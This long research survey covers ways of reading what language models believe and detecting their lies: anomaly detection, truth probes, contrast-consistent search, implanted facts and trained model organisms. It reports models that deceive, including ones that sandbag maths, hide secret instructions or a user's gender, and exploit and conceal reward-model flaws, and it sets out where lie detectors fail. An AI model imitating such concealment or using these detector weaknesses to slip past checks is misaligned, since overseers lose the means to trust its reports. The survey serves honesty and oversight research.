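### Words that need context

A model and its investigators may use the same word to refer to different things. Training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires, and what it refers to may depend on who is asking and why. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. If someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago, the AI should say yes, even though nothing in its description has stayed the same. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike,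 it should say no. To answer correctly in both cases, the AI needs information about which kinds of change matter to the person asking.

A model can also make finer distinctions than the people questioning it. "Jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people didn't tell apart until the 19th century. If a thief before then had replaced the jadeite in an owner's vault with nephrite, a model that distinguished the two could still truthfully answer that the vault contained jade. The owner would have had no way to ask which mineral it was. For the same reason, a question that worked on one version of a model may become ambiguous after further training teaches the model new distinctions.

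Transplanting makes it harder to supply context. Investigators can define their terms in the donor prompt, for example by stating that a perfect replica doesn't count as the diamond. But they copy only one activation, and the later layers attend to the text of the run under investigation, where the definition doesn't appear. The definition therefore has an effect only if the copied activation reflects it. To check this, investigators could transplant activations from two donor prompts, one that counts replicas as the diamond and one that doesn't, into a run where somebody has replaced the diamond with a replica. If both donors produce the same answer, the definition was probably lost.

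### Asking whether the answer came about in the usual way

After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to an approach that doesn't require anyone to translate "diamond" into the model's terms. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Researchers would collect many cases where the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does, then look inside the predictor for an explanation of why it forecasts such steady images. The explanation might be, roughly, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For a new plan that also leads to footage of the diamond, they would check whether this explanation still accounts for the forecast.

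Two frames of video usually show the same diamond because its atoms stay in a stable arrangement. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between the frames, the images still match, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation fails even if the replica is accurate to the atom, because the arrangement matches only because the thief reproduced it.

More formally, let f be some property of the forecast, D the set of ordinary cases and x* the new one. Researchers ask how much of the difference

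f(x*) − average of f over D

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D. An input can look ordinary and still count as an anomaly if the model processes it in an unusual way. The drawback is that investigators learn only that something unusual happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives a tentative reason to expect this to be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, which is that failed attempts to tamper with several measurements may leave evidence.

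Investigators could use the same idea to check a hijacked answer. They would take inserted questions with known answers as the ordinary cases and ask whether the model produced the answer to their real question in the same way. ARC suggests a similar exercise, in which a story character gets a fact wrong and researchers have to determine whether the model doesn't know the fact or expects the character not to know it. But if the model had answered the ordinary questions by predicting what people would say, investigators would be treating that as normal. The model may also have no single usual way of answering, since the important components in Variengien and Winsor's study varied so much between prompts.

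Early experiments used "quirky" models, which researchers train to make systematic errors when a prompt mentions Bob but not when it mentions Alice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the researchers recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then fitted a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. They scored each new case x by its distance from the mean, adjusted for how the outputs normally vary:

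distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The detector then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen any of Bob's. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detector. Some worked well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the methods might suit low-stakes uses but needed to improve before high-stakes use.

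Newer results are better on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how well examples from a trusted set account for a model's output. On a standard benchmark for image models, their method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also improved on earlier methods for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models deliberately made harder to analyse. But a planted backdoor gives a model two clearly different mechanisms, and ARC had warned that backdoors are a more artificial case than distinguishing a real diamond from a tampered camera.

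The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now spends most of its effort on the more basic problem of explaining a network's behaviour at all. *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's work on simple networks with random weights. ARC conjectures that, for anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, some method that analyses the network's structure does at least as well. The researcher who wrote the 2026 account for ARC, speaking only for himself, lists anomaly detection as optional and mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

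Critics doubt that the explanations would capture what matters. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one critic points out that an explanation would have to cover a model's scheming even if the scheming didn't affect its performance in training, without also having to cover everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

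In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes explanations would let developers train a model according to what causes its observations, but says ARC has done little work on this use of explanations recently because finding them will probably be harder.

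## When an internal answer counts as a belief

The four versions of the vault run can show whether the answer to an inserted question depends on the diamond itself or on the footage. The fifth premise also requires the answer to be one the model itself would rely on. A model writing a detective story keeps track of both where the thief hid the diamond and where the detective thinks it is, and an inserted question might retrieve either. To identify the model's own view, investigators need an account of what makes an internal state a belief.

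Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs at all, because all they do is predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system's objective doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans keep track of many truths. A network might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Whether any network does so is an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet before it is useful to call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

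### Applying the four standards to an inserted question

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test. The representation should be right about most things the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Investigators can insert questions they can already answer, starting with obvious ones, just as someone decoding an unknown language would ask about chairs in the room before monetary policy. The answers to the transplanted questions about cities and characters passed this test. But the test can only use settled questions, and true answers to those also tend to be easy to verify online or accepted by most scientists. A process that tracked one of these other properties instead of truth would also pass.

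Coherence means that the answers fit together. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being in the vault and 0.8 to the guard being awake, it should give both together a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. An auditor can check this without knowing where the diamond is, which makes coherence attractive when there are no labels. However, an owner fooled by the camera also has coherent opinions, so a process that predicts the owner's answers would pass.

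Uniformity means that the same way of reading beliefs works across subjects. Hijacking has an advantage over probing here because the model puts the answer into words itself, so investigators don't need to train a decoder. They still have to decide where to insert the question, and the right place varied with the task in the list and image experiments. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could track the truth differently in every subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject without knowing where to look. A theory that predicted where to insert each kind of question would solve this problem.

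The hardest standard for hijacking to meet is use, which requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to do. If the question arose only because investigators inserted it, the model's plans can't have depended on the answer. But investigators can test whether the answer and the plans come from the same record. They could alter the record behind the answer, as the Dallas experiment did by replacing Texas with California, and see whether the model's next action changes too. If only the answer changes, it came from a record that the model doesn't act on.

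Such a test also requires knowing something about the agent's goals. An agent that wants to inform people and one that wants to deceive them both benefit from true beliefs, but they will act differently on the same belief. For example, an agent that wants the thief to succeed won't call the guards even if it knows the diamond is gone.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

The case for requiring all four standards comes largely from methods that relied on only one. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The statements covered six topics, such as animals and cities, and the probes did well on topics they had not seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. Their probes correctly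 classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

The training statements included very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Probes that ignored the negation completely would have scored about 18%, because they would have got wrong whatever they had previously got right, so the negation had some effect, but far too little. The researchers then trained new probes on the original version of every test statement and on 550 labelled negations about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

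More varied training would probably produce better probes, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept, but they expect other properties that coincide with truth to be harder to remove from a dataset than a missing "not". A later test of the same kind of probe supports their caution. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested the classifier on factual sentences written by a language model, which are mostly what an auditor would be checking. The paper concluded that the classifier's accuracy was inadequate for real use, and adjusting the threshold didn't help much.

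When a probe disagrees with a model's own answer, that doesn't show the model is lying, even if the probe is accurate. Liu, Casper and colleagues examined such disagreements in *Cognitive Dissonance* and found that the probe often did better only because it was better calibrated on questions where the model was unsure. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and a probe gives it 0.45, their verdicts differ, but neither number shows a firm belief that the model is hiding.

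### Searching for consistency without labels

A probe trained on people's labels may learn to predict their judgements, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by relying on coherence in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from the activation for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last.

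The probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. Alone, it would let the probe output 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards the probe for making one of the probabilities low. The table shows how this works for a single question.

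| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the probe's final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85. In the bottom row it is 0.15, with the same loss. The method can therefore separate the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

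Over ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones even though its output was less reliable.

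#### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the prompt ends with the word "Banana". Let the probe output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when it does, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, which is lower than the 0.05 in the table, even though the probe has ignored what the question asks. (A real probe can only approach 0 and 1, so its loss would be slightly above zero.)

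The proof shows that such probes would score perfectly, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

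In a test with a more realistic distraction, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, so the result doesn't prove that they had found a representation of her opinion.

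In another version, the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question being tested. Earlier examples showed that she always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer here, although plots of the activations suggested that these methods could also pick up her opinion.

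Farquhar and colleagues also compared the method with one that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the pairs of activations differ most. The two made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little. Their results seemed to depend on what was most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, but that the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

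Burns had earlier suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Adding more consistency conditions wouldn't rule these out, since other people's beliefs also tend to be consistent. Inserted questions have the same problem. Checking that the answers are coherent can expose a noisy process, but not one that reports Alice's view.

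### Truth directions and steering along them

The failure on negations led researchers to look for representations that stay coherent across combinations of sentences. Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, looked for a truth direction, a single direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein read Marks and Tegmark's results as weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction sometimes differed even between closely related statements, such as "X is in country Y" and its negation. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single truth feature that covers them all.

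They also found that probes worked better at later layers for logically more complex sentences. This would make sense if the model evaluated the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" before the whole. If so, a probe that reads one fixed layer could miss a belief that the model forms later, and investigators would need to know how complex a sentence is to choose which layer to read.

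To test whether models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark gave them prompts such as "Determine whether the following statement is true or false: Paris is in France". They moved the activations along the truth direction and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". They reported that this could make a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa. We would not expect this effect if the probe had merely found a correlate of truth.

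The evidence is still narrow because the prompt required a verdict. The direction might control which of two words the model outputs but play no role when the model reasons about Paris for some other purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. A user who is about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation to give advice. Herrmann and Levinstein offer this as an illustration, and wrote in 2024 that there were no comprehensive tests of whether models use such representations across different tasks.

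Newer studies have tended to ask whether a model is lying in its reply, not just whether a statement it reads is true. They also cover much larger models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Prompts told the models either to be honest or to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. More capable models' lies were easier to detect, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and the detectors' accuracy. The researchers take this as some evidence that representations of honesty become more accessible as models improve. But even the best detector that read a single layer of GLM 5.1, one of the models, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes.)

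### Facts implanted by training

Researchers could test a belief detector more convincingly if they knew in advance what a model believed. One way to arrange this is to implant a false belief in the model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) compares several methods, including putting the false claim in the prompt and editing the model's internals directly. In another, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes documents consistent with the claim, and the researchers train the target model on them.

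A model can repeat an implanted fact without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Whether the fact affects related tasks, including rough numerical estimates that depend on it only through several steps of reasoning. For example, a model that believed a city had ten times its real population should also give a much higher estimate of how many dentists work there.
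- Whether the belief survives when someone challenges it directly or the model examines it critically.
- Whether linear probes find that the model represents the implanted fact in the same way as facts it learned normally.

The estimates come closest to testing whether the model uses the fact, since it has to draw on the fact to do something else. The probes are less independent evidence because they have the weaknesses described above.

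Prompting and direct editing failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often implanted facts that behaved much like ordinary knowledge, except that facts contradicting basic knowledge about the world were brittle, and the model represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

This makes implanted facts a useful but imperfect test for hijacking. If a model deeply holds a false belief that hardly anyone shares, an inserted question should retrieve that belief. A process that predicts what most people would say should give the ordinary answer instead, so the two would differ, as they rarely do on questions with known answers. But training on documents teaches a model what documents say as well as what is true. After reading thousands of texts that state the implanted fact, the model may also predict that people would state it. To separate belief from prediction, researchers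 would need documents that support the fact while showing people who deny it or have never heard of it.

### Beliefs with no single location

All of this assumes that the model contains a belief to find. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) question the assumption that a belief corresponds to one variable in a model's computation. That assumption might sometimes hold. Some models, for instance, have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request. But a model could also store the same fact in several ways and use different ones depending on how someone phrases the question. Or a belief might consist of many simpler states, with no single variable that represents them all.

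The most difficult possibility is a belief that exists only in how the whole process behaves. A chess program that searches through possible moves can know that one move is better than another. That knowledge comes from the search as a whole, and no single stored fact expresses it. Angelou and Smith compare someone looking for such a fact to a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries in Oxford and then asks where the university is.

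Defenders of probing have no good reply to this objection, because probing needs a stored answer to read. Hijacking depends less on a stored answer. Someone can find out which of two moves the chess program prefers by giving it the position and letting it search, without finding where the preference is stored. If a model's belief about the diamond is similarly spread across many parts, putting a question to the right process could still bring those parts together. Redundant storage would also be less of a problem, because investigators could insert several phrasings of the question and compare the answers.

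But testing whether an agent uses a belief is harder if the belief isn't stored in a particular place. Replacing Texas with California worked because the model stored the intermediate answer somewhere researchers could edit. Without such a place, they would have to change the situation itself and compare the inserted answer with the agent's behaviour over many runs.

The model may also have had no definite belief before it was asked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who gets to the office and realises that they have left their keycard at home. There may be no fact of the matter about whether they believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface, although they could give an answer if pressed. Similarly, an inserted question could produce a clear answer even if the model had never held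 that belief in any form. This matters mainly if the investigators want to know what the model was acting on, rather than what it would conclude.

### The shortage of reliable examples

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a more practical objection. To test a detector, researchers need cases where they know that a model believes one thing and says another. Their paper argues that the field has too few such cases and that more are hard to collect because labelling a reply as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and intends.

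Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalising it if it mentioned nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The training could have produced a plan to evade detection, or a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

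Models also play roles. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction, so it may not have been trying to deceive anybody.

The third difficulty is that researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same in another. This affects hijacking most directly. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed. By contrast, when the prompt set up one of the benchmark's fictional scenarios, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked. If a question inserted after the Qwen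 prompt returned "Qwen", a researcher who had labelled that answer as a lie would conclude that the method had failed, even though it might have reported the model's belief correctly.

This way of assigning labels is still in use. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie-detecting probes on an existing dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same when it is told to deceive, which is probably safe for trivia but less so for questions about the model's identity or situation.

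#### Possible remedies

Researchers could set aside intent and look only for statements that a model knows to be false. This removes some of the difficulty, and it suits hijacking, which targets beliefs rather than motives. But Smith and colleagues point out that whether a statement is a known falsehood still depends on what the model believes in that context. Agents may provide better evidence than chatbots, because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent says the diamond is safe while it sends guards after the thief, its action is a reason to doubt its statement. But naturally occurring cases like this also have many possible explanations, and researchers would have to rule out confusion and habit in each one.

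Another remedy is to build model organisms and check their beliefs more carefully. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven existing families of open models trained for such experiments and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically. The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms, based on two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Each has a hidden behaviour, such as underperforming on maths questions in English, which it describes in its reasoning and denies in its replies. The researchers checked that a model held its hidden belief by looking for it in the written reasoning, and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it.

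Written reasoning can be misleading too, especially when researchers have trained the model on it. So they also tested some of the models on new tasks where the hidden belief mattered but wasn't mentioned. For models that secretly assume the user's gender, one task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending can depend on the speaker's gender. These models showed the intended assumption in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The models that underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, including ones disguised as interview puzzles. These results are evidence that the models use the belief, since it affects tasks that don't involve stating it.

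The detectors performed much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The table gives median scores for three of them. The first is a probe that reads the activations of the reply. The second reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
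|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, regardless of the threshold. The probe on the reply kept an AUROC of 0.75 while its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, so part of its failure may come from a threshold that no longer fits. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold problem when they repeated an influential 2025 study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in how the study's code set the threshold, the figure was 73%.

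The "did you lie?" probe comes closest of the three to asking an internal question, because it reads the model's state while the model answers a question about its own honesty. It still reached 0.85 on models prompted to hide the user's gender, so its lower score on the trained versions seems to come from the training rather than the kind of secret.

A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning. More generally, researchers can show that a model holds a belief it denies only if some method detects that belief, so they can only build test cases in which at least one method already works. A hijacking technique could succeed on all 13 models and still be untested on the models that auditors worry about most, whose beliefs might not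 show up in their written reasoning or anywhere else that researchers know how to look.

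## Whether internal answers stay truthful when spoken ones do not

The sixth premise is that whatever distorts a model's replies does not also distort its internal answers. The main reason to believe this is that a model has to act on its internal answers, so false ones would make it act badly.

### The argument from reliance

Suppose owners rate the vault agent more highly when it reports good news, so it has learned in training to say every night that the diamond is safe. The agent also decides when to send guards after a thief.

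1. The agent decides whether to send guards by using an answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?"
2. When that answer is wrong, the agent sends guards at the wrong times and scores worse.
3. Training therefore corrects errors in the answer.
4. The reward for good news affects only the nightly report.
5. The answer that guides the guards therefore stays accurate even though the report doesn't.
6. A question that investigators insert gets the answer that guides the guards.

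The argument doesn't apply to an agent that only writes reports. If some other system controls the guards, the agent can write "the diamond is safe" every night without working out where the diamond is. An inserted question might get the same answer because the model hasn't worked out any other.

An agent that does control the guards needs an answer only as accurate as its decisions require. Let p be its probability that the diamond is gone, c the cost of sending the guards, and L the loss they would prevent if it is gone. Sending them is worthwhile when

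p × L > c

If L is 100 times c, the agent should send guards whenever p is above 1%, so it should send them whether it puts the probability of theft at 5% or 95%. Training that scores only the use of the guards would give both estimates the same score, but an investigator would conclude from the first that the diamond was probably safe and from the second that it was probably gone. Treating every gun as loaded likewise works well, even though the assumption is usually false.

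A model that says one thing and acts on another also has to keep two answers, and the private one takes up capacity. Training favours keeping the private answer only if acting on the public one would hurt performance more than giving up that capacity does. A lie that rarely affects what the model does could therefore replace the truth altogether. Some of the answers auditors most want rarely affect what the model does, because they are about the model itself. A false belief about whether the camera works would soon cause trouble, but a model can pursue a goal well with a wrong description of that goal, as people often do.

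Even when the model keeps an accurate private answer, a question built from words might instead reach the process that writes the nightly reports, or one that predicts what people would say.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that rewarding good news affects only the agent's reports. Training adjusts any weights that help raise the score, and the agent's reports and decisions pass through the same layers, so the reward could affect its decisions too.

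### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can test the argument on models trained to use a fact while denying that they know it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

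The researchers read the models' activations in two ways. The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it, W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Cywiński and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the model's whole reply and removed the words it had written.

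A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, about 16,000 in this case:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The d's are the directions, b is a constant, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one activation. Researchers work out what a direction stands for from the texts that activate it or the words it most resembles.

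Each method got ten attempts per model. With five candidate words per attempt, the logit lens found the secret at least once for 75% of the models and the autoencoder for 55%. With one candidate, each found it for 35%. Asking for the word never worked, and crafted requests worked for 17.5% of the models. But writing the start of the model's reply after a few rounds of the game worked for 70%, and a second language model given only the hints guessed the word for 95%. The researchers acknowledge that a secret is easy to find when an outsider can guess it from the conversation.

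In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues studied the secret word again, in the same paper that introduced the model that hides the user's gender. They added a model based on Llama 3.3 70B that receives an ordinary request along with an encoded instruction, for example to answer in the style of a telegram. The model follows the instruction but doesn't reveal what it says. They also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training. In an earlier draft, they had trained the word and gender models without this chat, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective on the secret word. The 20 models from May were trained only on the game, so their results may be inflated in the same way.

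The auditor, a small language model, had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secretive model, sometimes with extra information. Besides the logit lens and the autoencoder, the researchers tried listing the words whose input representations were closest to the activation. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender (for which chance is 50%). For the instruction, it gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

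| Secret and type of prompt | Exchange only | Logit lens | Autoencoder descriptions | Closest words | Best conversational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, asked for a hint | 42 | 84 | 62 | 85 | not tested |
| Word, asked directly | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Instruction, ordinary request | 24 | 19 | 20 | 49 | not tested |
| Instruction, asked directly | 13 | 21 | 26 | 52 | 97 |
| Gender, ordinary question | 52 | 68 | 85 | 56 | not tested |
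| Gender, asked directly | 50 | 66 | 87 | 58 | 98 |

The best-scoring conversational method had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which worked because training had taught only the assistant to keep the secret. The same information taken from the original models, before they learned any secrets, mostly didn't help the auditor. For example, with the logit lens on the original model, the auditor guessed the secret word 19% of the time, less often than when it saw only the exchange.

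The gender results are the most encouraging for the sixth premise. The training included 150 examples of refusing to state the user's gender, but when the model refused, the auditor could still guess correctly from its activations 87% of the time. The best method varied with the secret, though, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which method to trust. The list of closest words sometimes included words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor.

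#### Using a secret and being asked about it

Using the logit lens, the auditor scored 84% when the model was giving hints but only 4% when someone asked for the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. It needs some representation of gold to give a useful hint about "gold", but it can say "I can't reveal the word" whatever the word is.

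The other two secrets don't show this gap. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so the model may decode it whatever the user asks. A direct question about gender brings up the subject, which may be enough to activate what the model has learned.

The model's activations carry the secret word when the model needs it and mostly don't otherwise, which fits the argument from reliance well. An auditor would therefore do better to give the model a task that requires the secret and read its activations while it works. The result also suggests a problem for hijacking, because inserting "What is the secret word?" might trigger the same stock refusal inside the model as asking it does in conversation. Inserting a question whose answer depends on the secret could avoid this. With the vault agent, "Where should the guards go next?" may work better than "Is the diamond in the vault?" These experiments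 read activations without inserting any questions, so they test neither possibility.

All these secrets also came from a single, short round of training. The researchers warn that secrets a model picks up during longer training may be spread more widely through its activations and harder to read.

### Five ways to make a model lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) compared many methods on five kinds of dishonesty. No method could use labelled examples from the situations it would be tested on, because an auditor wouldn't have them.

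Two of the situations used Claude Sonnet 3.7 without further training. In the first, which the researchers call harm pressure, the model answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are asked neutrally, but incorrectly when the user says they want to do something like steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. (The researchers wrote the opening bracket of the model's answer because it often refused otherwise.) In the second, the model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, such as a campaign worker talking to a voter.

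The remaining three used specially trained models. One solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password. Another follows secret instructions written in cipher and denies knowing about them. The last, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, has learned to exploit flaws in the systems that score its replies during training, and to hide that it does so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong.

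Further training on unrelated confessions was the most effective way to get honest replies. In one training example, a car-repair assistant admits to a customer that its instructions tell it to play down safety faults. This training raised the average rate of honest replies from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Steering towards honesty helped less. Adding random noise to the activations helped only the password-locked model.

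Wang and colleagues detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82 by quoting a reply back to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asking whether it contained false statements. The score rose to 0.88 with a model trained on confessions and prompted to be honest, but was only 0.54, close to guessing, with a steered model as the judge. Asking "did you lie?" as a follow-up in the original conversation worked less well than quoting the reply in a new one.

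This supports the sixth premise in one respect. Training a model to lie in one setting didn't reliably make it misjudge the same lie in another, so the knowledge that the statement was false was still available. But the researchers put little effort into building models that lie consistently across settings, and a model with a reason to protect its lie might do so.

The password-locked model, for example, didn't have to work out the correct solution and then hide it, because its training rewarded it for imitating a weaker model whenever the password was missing. Some evidence suggests it can recognise its errors. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. Combining confession training with honesty prompts recovered 58% of the accuracy it has with the password.

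Honesty was lowest in the model with the hidden objective, as we would expect from the argument from reliance when the fact concerns the model's own goals. Honesty reached 36% with confession training, compared with 10% with honesty prompts. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much the model knows about its objective, and if it knows little, no method could do much better.

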